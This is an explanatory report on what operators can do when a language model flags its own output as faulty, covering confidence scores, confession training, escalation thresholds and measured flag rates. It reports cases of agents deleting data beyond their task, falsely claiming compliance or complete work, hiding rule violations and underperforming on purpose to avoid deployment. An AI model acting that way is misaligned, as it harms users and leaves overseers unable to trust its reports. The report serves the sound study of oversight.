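# What deployed AI systems should do when a model flags its own output as faulty

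## What a self-flag is and what can follow from it

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a request. Companies build such models into services that answer customers, write code and operate other software. Some of the output is faulty, meaning that an answer is wrong or incomplete, or that an action breaks the model's instructions. Often the model also produces a self-flag, or flag for short, which is a signal that its own output is or may be faulty. Examples are a low confidence attached to an answer and a statement that the model skipped a step. A flag has no effect by itself, so the operator, the organisation that runs the service, has to decide beforehand what the surrounding software does when one arrives.

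Suppose an online retailer runs an assistant that answers questions about orders and returns and can issue refunds. A customer asks how long she has to return headphones. The assistant says thirty days, but the retailer's policy is fourteen. If the assistant also reports 40% confidence in that answer, that report is a flag, and the retailer's software could stop the answer before the customer reads it.

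Other safeguards might catch the same mistake, but they work differently and fail for different reasons. A monitoring model is a separate program that reads the first model's work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that covers all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers; the company's internal version pages people who can stop a job. (The card also counts "flags" for misaligned behaviour, but there the word has another common sense, a mark given to the model rather than raised by it.) A content filter looks for prohibited kinds of material. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes one that can block harmful content in a prompt or a response, or mask parts of it. That filter would let "thirty days" through because the phrase is harmless.

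A user's complaint differs from a self-flag mainly in its timing, because someone must first receive the faulty output and notice the fault. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that Claude, Anthropic's model, had deleted both the syllabus and a year of the professor's lecture notes. The article quotes an admission from Claude that begins "You're right to be angry", so the professor had evidently found the loss already, and an admission that late adds little to the complaint.

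A self-flag takes little extra computation and can draw on probabilities that the model computed while writing. Its weakness is that it comes from the same model as the answer. A model that has learned the wrong returns policy may well check its answer against that same policy and find no error.

### The forms a flag takes

The most mechanical flag is a number that the operator computes from the model's own probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses, as its simplest confidence score, the average log-probability of the tokens in the final answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, averaging their logarithms and converting the result back to a probability gives about 0.71. This score measures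 how probable the wording was under the model, which is only loosely related to how likely the answer is to be true.

Alternatively, the operator can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. *I-CALM* (2026) gives practical reasons for preferring this method. It works when the operator has only black-box access to the model, and a system can act on the stated figure directly, whereas token scores vary with the length and phrasing of an answer and with the rule for combining them.

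A model's stated confidence and the confidence derived from its token probabilities are not interchangeable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the two in four models, which rated their answers on a ten-class scale, and found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4. The stated ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but each measure helped predict whether a model would decline to answer, even when the analysis controlled for the other. An operator who switches from one measure to the other should therefore measure the new signal's error rates.

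A model can also assess more than its confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models assess themselves on six other dimensions across 38 tasks. The effort a model reported was the best predictor of failure on tasks heavy in reasoning, but reported ability and confidence were better predictors on tasks that mostly required recalling facts. All these graded signals need a threshold at which the system stops acting on the output as it stands.

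"I don't know" is the plainest flag and needs no threshold. It leaves the operator with little to decide if it replaces the answer, because there is then nothing to deliver or show a reviewer, whereas a model that writes "I'm not sure, but probably thirty days" has still given an answer. A related case falls outside the definition of a self-flag. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trains models to choose, before attempting a query, between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. That choice is a forecast about the request, made before there is any output that could be faulty.

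A self-check comes after the answer. In the version known as P(True), which *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* also uses, the model receives the question and its own proposed answer in a fresh prompt and judges whether the answer is true. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares two accounts of confidence to explain how a model can reject an answer it has just written. In the first, a single signal both picks the answer and sets the confidence in it, which leaves little room for a model to pick an answer and at once judge it wrong. In the second, confidence comes from a partly independent evaluation of the finished answer. The paper holds that this partial independence makes error detection possible.

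Finally, the model can report on whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model trained to give such a report on request. In the report, the model lists the requirements for its answer, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes any judgments it is unsure about. In one example, the task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not meet these counts, so it wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences as though it had. It then reported that the answer had failed the requirement. A confidence score might have missed this failure, because the letter broke an instruction rather than stating a doubtful fact.

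### What the flag is about

The remedy depends on the fault. When the flag concerns a fact, as with the headphones, a second attempt may help if the model has the information it needs. For example, it may have misread a returns policy in the text it was given. If the policy isn't in that text, the model would be guessing again, so it is better for the service to look the policy up or give no answer.

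An output that fails to follow an instruction is usually easier to repair. The request already defines a correct output, and the model can use the flag to name the requirement it missed, so the system can send that requirement back to the model and ask for a new version.

Withholding or retrying a flagged output can't undo an action the model has already taken. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* describes how a developer, Nick Davidov, let Anthropic's Claude Cowork tidy a desktop, and its script deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. The model plainly reported the mistake, and Davidov recovered the photographs from an earlier iCloud backup after calling Apple support. Software that withheld every flagged message would have suppressed the report he needed, and a retry could have run the script again.

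Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports another case, in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds and listed the rules it had broken only after the user asked for an explanation. Here too the remedy was a restored copy, which the hosting company Railway supplied. When a model flags its own action, then, the flag is valuable for how soon it starts a repair, and whether a repair is possible depends on arrangements made long before.

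Most actions do seem to be reversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified close to a million individual actions by software built on the company's models and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. The paper's example of an irreversible action, however, is sending an email to a customer, and the retailer's assistant does something similar all day. Once the customer has read "thirty days", the retailer can correct the answer but can't take it back, so a flag on an answer is most useful if the software holds the answer until the check has run.

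### Four responses, and products that offer them

An operator can respond to a flag in four basic ways. Abstention means withholding the flagged output and telling the user that the system won't give an answer. Resampling means discarding the output and generating another, which takes more computing time and adds some delay. Escalation means passing the output to a person, who decides what happens to it. Silent logging means delivering the output unchanged and recording the flag where the user does not see it, for the operator to study later.

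Commercial software has offered choices like these for some time. DataRobot, a company whose platform runs predictive models for businesses, lets operators attach "humility rules" to a model in service. Each rule pairs a trigger with an action and applies to every prediction as the model makes it. The company's *Set up humility rules* lists a trigger called "uncertain prediction". For a model that sorts cases into two classes, the operator sets a lower and an upper bound, and the rule fires when the model's probability falls between them (between 0.4 and 0.6, for instance). This is fully a self-flag, because the sign of doubt is the model's own score. For a model that predicts a quantity, the same trigger fires when the predicted value lies outside a set range, which is closer to a plausibility check by the operator. The other standard triggers check the incoming data rather than the model's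 confidence in its output.

The operator can have the system take one of three actions: replace the prediction with a fixed value, return an error, or do nothing. Returning an error is abstention. Doing nothing is close to silent logging, except that the response still includes information about the rule, which the software that requested the prediction may or may not show to an end user. Replacement doesn't exactly match any of the four responses. DataRobot suggests using it to insert a "safe" value, one that carries the least risk when the model is unsure. That can work when the output is a number or a category, but a free-form answer to a customer has no obvious safe value except a stock sentence that amounts to abstention.

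When the same prediction triggers several DataRobot rules, returning an error takes priority over replacing the prediction, whatever order the rules are listed in. But both of the ready-made rules that DataRobot recommends leave the prediction unchanged. DataRobot explains that this lets an operator see how often a rule is triggered, and whether its condition was well chosen, before the rule affects anyone.

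DataRobot's standard menu has no resampling, which would be of little use because a conventional predictive model returns the same number for the same input. Language models can return different outputs for the same input, and software for them does include resampling. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* lets an operator ask the model again, up to a set number of times, with an error message explaining what was wrong. The operator can also choose to return nothing, or to deliver the output unchanged and log the failure. A separate validator, such as a check for toxic language, triggers these actions, but an operator could also connect them to a self-flag.

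Escalation to a person is most familiar from coding agents. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its programming agent, stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But it currently stops mostly to ask for direction, and few of the common reasons for stopping look like flags on finished work. In 35% of stops, the largest group, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before an action.

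### Why good flagging still produces mostly false flags

To compare the responses, suppose the retailer's assistant produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 5% are faulty. The model flags 80% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones. These invented rates describe a fairly good flag.

The day's outputs then include 500 faulty ones and 9,500 sound ones. The model flags 80% of the faulty outputs, which gives 400 true flags, and 5% of the sound ones, which gives 475 false flags. The 100 faulty outputs it doesn't flag are missed faults.

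| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Sound | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Flag precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty. Here it is 400 out of 875, or 46%, so a person who opens a flagged output will find nothing wrong more than half the time. The 100 missed faults make up 1.1% of the 9,125 unflagged outputs.

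Precision is low because faults are rare. Sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so flagging 5% of the sound outputs produces more flags than flagging 80% of the faulty ones. Before a flag, the odds that an output is faulty are 1 to 19. The model is 16 times as likely to flag a faulty output as a sound one, so a flag raises those odds to 16 to 19, slightly worse than even.

The flag is still useful, because it raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 46%. A flagged output is about forty times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one. But the flag doesn't justify treating every flagged output as wrong. If the retailer withheld all 875 flagged answers, it would stop 400 faulty ones and lose 475 good ones.

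Catching more faults barely raises precision. A model that flagged every faulty output, and still flagged 5% of sound ones, would reach only 51%. Cutting the flags on sound outputs from 5% to 1% would leave 95 false flags beside the 400 true ones and raise precision to 81%. Precision falls if the assistant becomes more accurate while its flagging rates stay the same. If the retailer switched to a model with faults in 2.5% of its outputs instead of 5%, customers would get better answers, but only 29% of the flags would be true.

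## How far a model's report on itself can be trusted

The example assumes that the retailer's assistant flags 80% of its faulty outputs and 5% of its sound ones, but a real operator has to measure both rates. Research on models' reports about themselves gives reason to expect that the real rates will be worse and will change from one version of a model to the next.

A self-report can fail in three ways. Suppose the assistant again tells a customer she has thirty days to return her headphones, when the policy allows fourteen. The model may not notice the mistake, because nothing it has read or learned conflicts with thirty days. Or it may have the fourteen-day policy in its context, and even mention it in its reasoning, yet still give the wrong answer without a flag. In both cases, the operator sees a wrong answer with no flag. The third failure is a false flag, where the model reports an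 error even though thirty days is correct.

A model's report on its own output can fail in three ways, each needing a different repair. If the model doesn't detect a fault, it needs better information or an outside check, because pressing it to be honest won't help. If it detects the fault but doesn't report it, different training or a direct question may get it to do so. If it flags too many correct outputs, a different threshold may be enough. Few experiments can separate all three failures. Researchers can count false flags only if they test correct outputs too, and they can't tell from the final text alone whether the model detected a fault it didn't report.

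### Training a model to confess

The confession training that OpenAI described in December 2025 mainly addresses models' failure to disclose faults in their answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a scoring program rewards a model's answers, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. The reward mixes correctness, helpfulness, style and safety, so an answer that hides a shortcut can score higher than one that admits it. OpenAI therefore trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to produce a second output, the confession, after the main answer. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

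The reward model checks all three parts of the confession: whether the list of requirements is complete, whether the verdicts are accurate, and whether the list of uncertainties covers the doubtful points. It has no answer key showing whether the model really complied.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that cheats on a task usually won't cheat on its confession too. On a hard programming task, for example, an honest solution might have a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the scorer half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how the trick worked, which the scorer can easily verify. If the scorer accepts such an admission more than half the time, honesty earns more than denial. The argument is weaker when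 the scorer can't find the fault unaided, because a report that nothing is wrong is then as hard to check as the answer itself.

OpenAI tested the idea on tasks like the letter with alternating sentence lengths, and deliberately used a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge in its answers. Its confessions became more accurate over the same training, and by the end they reported nearly all its failures.

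OpenAI's headline figure of 4.4% is the probability that the model broke its instructions and then did not confess, averaged over a set of tests. This average includes cases in which the model complied, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is larger. If the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations, and if it broke them in a tenth of cases, 44%. By the same measure, the retailer's assistant would score 1%, since 100 of its 10,000 outputs are unflagged faults, even though it fails to flag 20% of its faults. The tests were meant to induce misbehaviour, so the figure also doesn't predict a rate for ordinary use.

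OpenAI attributed almost all of the missed confessions to confusion rather than concealment, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This distinction is the least certain part of the study, since it depends on how the researchers interpreted individual cases. The study also counts false flags, in which the model complied with its instructions but confessed anyway.

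Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the earlier confessions already reported this or didn't mention it. When it had misbehaved, the later confessions more often named the requirement it had failed, while the earlier ones more often reported uncertainty. Some of the gain may therefore come from more thorough and decisive reports rather than greater honesty.

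Results on one test seemed to get worse after training. In that test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Most of the apparent failures after training were borderline: the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%. A researcher studying deception would count that as an incomplete confession, but it would be enough for the retailer, whose software only needs a report that the answer is wrong. A limit acknowledged in the post does affect the retailer, because a model may confess honestly in response to the questions people ask and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

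### Confidence in a consistent mistake

A model can't report an error it can't detect, and training may not teach it to detect one. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to answer it correctly. This prediction is a forecast rather than a flag, but flagging a factual answer would require much the same knowledge.

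The training appeared to work well. Before it, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics the training had left out. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the first figure comes from numbers the models wrote and the second from a probe, a small added component that reads an estimate off the model's internal activity.

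The researchers then asked what the estimate was tracking. They measured accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gives to the right option. They also measured consistency, which is how strongly the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread across the options. Equal probabilities give a consistency of 0, and certainty about one option gives 1. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is the same either way.

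On arithmetic questions close to the training material, one model's estimates correlated with accuracy at 0.99. On medical topics outside its training, they correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were badly wrong on questions where the model reliably chose the same incorrect option, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. When models that had learned to judge their own arithmetic were given science or medical questions, their estimates tracked consistency again. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case it may be unable to detect an error it makes consistently.

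The retailer could run into this without warning. Suppose it trains its assistant to estimate its confidence using thousands of past questions about electronics, and gets excellent results. It then starts selling furniture, which has a different returns policy. If the assistant keeps answering "thirty days", its confidence will be high each time and the flag will stay off.

Because a probe reads the estimate directly, the models could not withhold it, so the errors in this experiment are failures to detect mistakes. The largest model was still small by current standards, and none of the models reasoned before answering. A larger model that looks things up might catch more of its mistakes, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that training on confidence would be the cause.

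### Evidence in the log but not in the report

Software agents leave a log of their actions, so researchers can compare what an agent reports with what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, by asking them to review collections of files and explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Even by that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

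Only 19.6% of those incomplete reviews disclosed the gap. Another 52.8% falsely stated that they were complete, and the remaining 27.5% didn't mention whether they were. Reviews that disclosed a gap missed 76.8% of the defects that researchers had planted in the files, compared with 58.2% for reviews that falsely stated they were complete and 32.4% for those that had touched every file. Users therefore had good reason to act when a review disclosed a gap, but little reason to trust a review just because it didn't disclose one.

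OpenAI had already tried to train this behaviour away by giving its models impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues judged the agents' ordinary reports and never requested a separate confession, so this result doesn't show that confession training fails. But it does suggest that an operator shouldn't expect a model to report faults in its main output unprompted.

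Each agent's own log contained evidence of the gap, but the experiment can't show whether the model noticed it. Models that missed the gap are counted together with models that noticed it and said nothing. The results also don't show false flags, because the researchers put every run that touched all the files into one group, regardless of what the model reported.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to observing models fail to report their own faults. It gave twelve open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacked a second signature. The user who set the task had no authority to waive the rule. In some versions the rule appeared only in an internal document that the model had to open. A judge model then examined 178 violations and the final reports that followed them.

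| What the final report did | Violations |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed to have complied | 60 |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 |
| Disclosed the violation but justified it | 43 |
| Disclosed the violation plainly | 24 |
| Left the violation out | 2 |

Ignorance of the rules explains few of these violations. In 87 of the 98 judged violations where the rule was in a document, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. One agent, which needed a second signature for a research grant, noted that the exception route was for resending payments that a bank had returned. It used that route anyway and reported that it had acted "as per the documentation."

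Some of these agents may have misread the exception as permission, since an agent can write down a rule without recognising that its action breaks it. But misreading doesn't explain every case. In one run, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, notified thousands of subscribers, and falsely reported that the update was still a draft.

A reviewer who knows the rule could spot the problem in the 49 reports that described the action without calling it a violation, but software that searches those reports for an admission would find nothing. Models also differed a great deal. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 judged violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. These counts are small, and they come only from tasks on which the agent broke the rule only when the software urged it to finish. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models,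 and their analysis of reports covers only violations, so it can't show how often models report violations that didn't happen.

A milder version of the same problem occurs in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. In one, the agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that could be, the agent listed the directory and found 10.

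That agent could detect its error, but it didn't look until someone asked. A routine check against the log may expose some faults like this that the model doesn't report. How the operator asks for the check makes a large difference. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. They then built a checker on the same model that compared each claim with the log, guided by the kinds of error they had catalogued, and it found 87%. The checker was also right more often when it flagged a claim, 91% of the time compared with 79%. Both versions read another agent's work, so these results apply to outside checks rather than self-flags.

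### Reports of faults that are not there

Asking a model whether it did something wrong can also produce a false confession. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested this on a small scale by asking models about traits they had not been trained to show, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four such traits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. There were only 40 questions for each trait, and a model may sometimes invent a citation without special training, so a few of the confessions could have been true. The difference between models is still large enough to matter. If the retailer's assistant flagged 17.5% of its sound outputs instead of 5%, it would raise about 1,660 false flags a day rather than 475.

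*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) measures missed and false reports together. The researchers forced ten open models to begin their replies to harmful requests with supplied words, let them continue, and then asked whether they had intended the replies. Among the requests where the forced opening changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended an average of 25.3% of the resulting replies.

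The researchers also asked the same question after ordinary replies, which shows how often a model disowns something it chose to write. Qwen3-14B was the best at telling forced replies from ordinary ones, but it still claimed 12.7% of the forced replies as its own and disowned about 13% of the ordinary ones. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen models answered no almost every time, whether or not someone had.

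The models seem to have relied mostly on whether the reply was objectionable. Nguyen and colleagues altered six models to suppress an internal signal associated with refusing requests, and the difference between forced and genuine replies almost disappeared. When the forced opening was harmless, two of the Qwen models could no longer tell the replies apart, although two Gemma models still could. A wrong returns policy is harmless text, so this signal would not lead a model to disown it.

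Training the models to answer the question correctly improved their answers to that question but not to the one about tampering. It also made most of them more likely to go along with a harmful opening. The researchers recommend checking outputs independently wherever harm is possible. They can count both missed and false reports in their experiment, but they can't tell from a model's answer whether it failed to recognise the forced text or recognised it and still claimed it as its own.

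### Why an update can change the flag rate

An operator who has measured all this for one version of a model can't assume the figures hold for the next. The clearest evidence is in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), which describes training the same small model 20 times by the same procedure. In the task, Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers by arithmetic, using all of them, to reach a target, and a program can check the result exactly. The model had already learned to report failed attempts, and the new training rewarded it only for solving puzzles.

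The 20 versions performed similarly on the puzzles, solving between 34.0% and 49.0% of them, but they admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. Ten versions admitted a larger share than the starting model and ten admitted a smaller share, so the average barely moved and would have hidden the changes in individual versions.

Tiny rounding differences during training were enough to change how often models admitted their failures. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Feng and colleagues kept the training data and random seed fixed and changed only how the hardware divided up each batch of work, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six arrangements, the models admitted between 18.6% and 84.8% of their failures, while the share of puzzles they solved stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%.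 Repeating an arrangement produced an identical model every time.

The researchers argue that the reward left reporting almost unconstrained, so chance could push it either way. They tested this with the phrase "Thanks for the question." When training included the phrase but gave no rule for using it, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across versions. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, 19 of 20 versions followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. By that reasoning, a flag that depends on habit is more fragile than one the training explicitly requires.

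The experiment looks at reporting after failed attempts, so it measures only missed faults. The researchers say they can't tell whether a silent model failed to recognise its error or recognised it without saying so. One result suggests that failure to recognise errors wasn't the only obstacle to reporting them. Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent, and adding a message that the answer was wrong didn't make them any more consistent.

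A remedy called anchoring penalises the model during training for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. It cut the standard deviation of the admission rate across versions from 18.9 percentage points to 8.9. But it also lowered the success rate on the puzzles, and on a second task, finding the shortest path, success fell by about 8 points. A larger model with 7 billion parameters became more consistent and solved slightly more puzzles, but that result comes from one task. Anchoring makes the model's initial reporting habit more consistent, so it won't by itself make a model that rarely admits failure do so more often.

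These were small models on artificial tasks, and some other model families showed much less variation. But the retailer can't see how its supplier trained the latest version, and it can't apply anchoring to a model it only rents. Suppose an update cut the share of faults the assistant flags from 80% to 26%, near the bottom of the range on Countdown, and changed nothing else. The assistant would flag 130 of its 500 daily faults and miss 370, up from 100. An accuracy test would show no change, because 5% of outputs would still be faulty. The total number of flags would fall from 875 to 605, which the retailer might mistake for an improvement.

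A model's stated confidence can shift in a similar way. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on human feedback worsened GPT-4's calibration, an early example of the problem. The survey also distinguishes calibration from the ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and an update can damage either. If the retailer's assistant reported 95% confidence in every answer and was right 95% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold could separate the faulty answers from the right ones.

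To detect such changes, *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which the old and new versions lead to different outcomes, such as an answer from one and an escalation from the other. For example, suppose the retailer escalates every flagged output, and two versions each flag 875 of the same 10,000 requests but agree on only 500 of them. The total number of flags is the same, but 375 requests have lost a flag and another 375 have gained one, so the drift is 7.5%. This doesn't show which version is better, but comparing the outcomes identifies 750 requests for the retailer to inspect.

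Some of that drift may be ordinary variation between runs of the same version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' output, compares changes between versions with changes between repeated runs of one version. Moving to a new version changed more verdicts than repetition alone did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. The retailer could allow for ordinary variation in the same way, by running its old assistant twice before comparing it with the new one.

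Finally, someone has to check the new version's outputs for faults, including a sample of those it didn't flag. The retailer can reuse its old test questions but not the old list of wrong answers, because the new version may get different questions wrong.

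## The cost rule that turns a flag into an action

After the retailer measures how often its assistant's flags are right, it has to decide what a flag should trigger. The usual method comes from pattern recognition, the branch of engineering that builds machines, called classifiers, to sort inputs into classes. Some classifiers had a "reject option", which let them decline a doubtful case. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for using it, which is to reject a case only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of rejecting.

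In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases a system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. A designer might, for example, cap the error rate at 2% and look for the highest coverage within that limit. Stricter limits can greatly reduce coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that even for a simple family of classifiers, some data would force a system that guarantees no errors to reject every case.

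If the retailer delivers all 10,000 of its assistant's daily outputs, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 5%. If it holds back the 875 flagged outputs, coverage falls to 91.25% and selective risk to 1.1%. To choose, the retailer has to know what a wrong answer costs and what it costs to prevent one.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an output has probability p of being right. Let c_w be the cost of delivering a wrong output and c_l the cost of a person's review. Delivering a right output costs nothing. The expected cost of delivering is therefore (1 − p) × c_w, while the cost of a review is c_l whether or not the output was right. Delivering is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

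(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l

Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives the rule:

deliver if p ≥ 1 − c_l / c_w

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold has the lowest expected cost if the probabilities are accurate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review. If an error costs twice as much as a review, the system should act alone when it is at least 50% likely to be right. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 90%.

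### What the retailer should do with a flag

Suppose a wrong answer costs the retailer an average of $50 in refunds, repeated calls and lost customers. A review costs $4 of an employee's time, and we assume for now that the reviewer catches and corrects every fault, which real reviewers do not. Abstention costs $6, because many customers who get no answer will contact the retailer again. Delivering an answer is then cheaper than reviewing it when the probability that it is correct is above 1 − 4/50, or 92%.

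Flagged outputs are well below that, since only 54% of them are right. Delivering one costs 400/875 × $50, or $22.86 on average.

| Response to a flagged output | If a wrong answer costs $50 | If a wrong answer costs $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver it | $22.86 | $3.66 |
| Abstain | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Escalate it | $4.00 | $4.00 |

If a wrong answer costs only $8, the threshold drops to 50% and the same flagged output is just good enough to deliver. Silent logging counts as delivery here because the customer still receives the answer.

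The rule also applies to unflagged outputs. They are wrong 1.1% of the time and each error costs $50, so delivering one costs 55 cents on average, far less than a $4 review. The retailer's cheapest policy is to review the 875 flagged outputs for $3,500 and accept $5,000 of losses from the 100 missed faults, a total of $8,500 a day. Without the flag, it would have to treat all outputs alike. Delivering one would cost $2.50 on average, still less than a review, so it would deliver everything and lose $25,000 a day. The flag therefore saves the retailer $16,500 a day, even though most of the outputs it flags are correct.

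The 54% is an average over all flagged outputs, and some may be much more likely to be right than others. If the assistant gives a confidence score instead of a yes-or-no flag, the retailer can apply the rule to each output separately, delivering one with a 95% chance of being right and reviewing one with a 70% chance. But this works only if the scores are accurate.

### What happens when the confidence is wrong

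DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out the effect of a constant bias. If a model overstates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points, a threshold of 92% works like one of 82%. The model reports 95% for an answer with an 85% chance of being right, so the retailer delivers it at an expected cost of $7.50 instead of reviewing it for $4.

Underconfidence wastes reviews instead. If the assistant understates its chances by 10 points, even an answer that is certain to be right scores only 90%. No output reaches 92%, so the retailer pays $40,000 a day to review all 10,000, which is more than it would lose by ignoring the scores and delivering everything.

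An operator who has measured a constant bias can easily correct it by moving the threshold or recalibrating the scores. Recalibrating replaces each score with the share of outputs at that score that turned out to be right. Uneven errors are harder to correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. If the retailer knew that the assistant was overconfident about furniture, it could set one threshold for furniture and another for electronics.

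Recalibration also keeps the scores in the same order, and Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that such a correction can't repair a bad ranking. If the assistant gives its wrong answers higher scores than its right ones, the retailer needs a different scoring method.

### Leaving the decision to the model

An operator could instead let the model decide when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* tests how models make that decision, using records of real human choices. Eight models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas, served as a side check. After making a prediction, the model saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate it to a person.

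The researchers wanted to separate a model's willingness to take risks from its opinion of its own accuracy, so in most runs they gave it a hint with a known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. By varying that accuracy and recording how often each model escalated, they estimated its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

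The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100%, which comes from extending a fitted line, means that the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were all correct. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. Qwen3.5-9B had a threshold of 56%, while a much larger model in the same family had one of 81%. None of these values is wrong, because the researchers hadn't told the models in these runs what errors or escalations cost. But GPT-5-mini's threshold only suits an operator for whom an error costs about twice as much as a review. Delivering an output with a 53% chance of being right would cost the retailer $23.50 on average.

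The researchers then removed the hint and compared each model's escalation rate with its earlier pattern to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). The measure is indirect, and several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so individual estimates may be rough. Averages could also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% overall, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of comment.

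Telling the models about costs helped some of them. In this test, the researchers told the models in the prompt that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so a model should escalate when its answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. They scored each decision against that threshold.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
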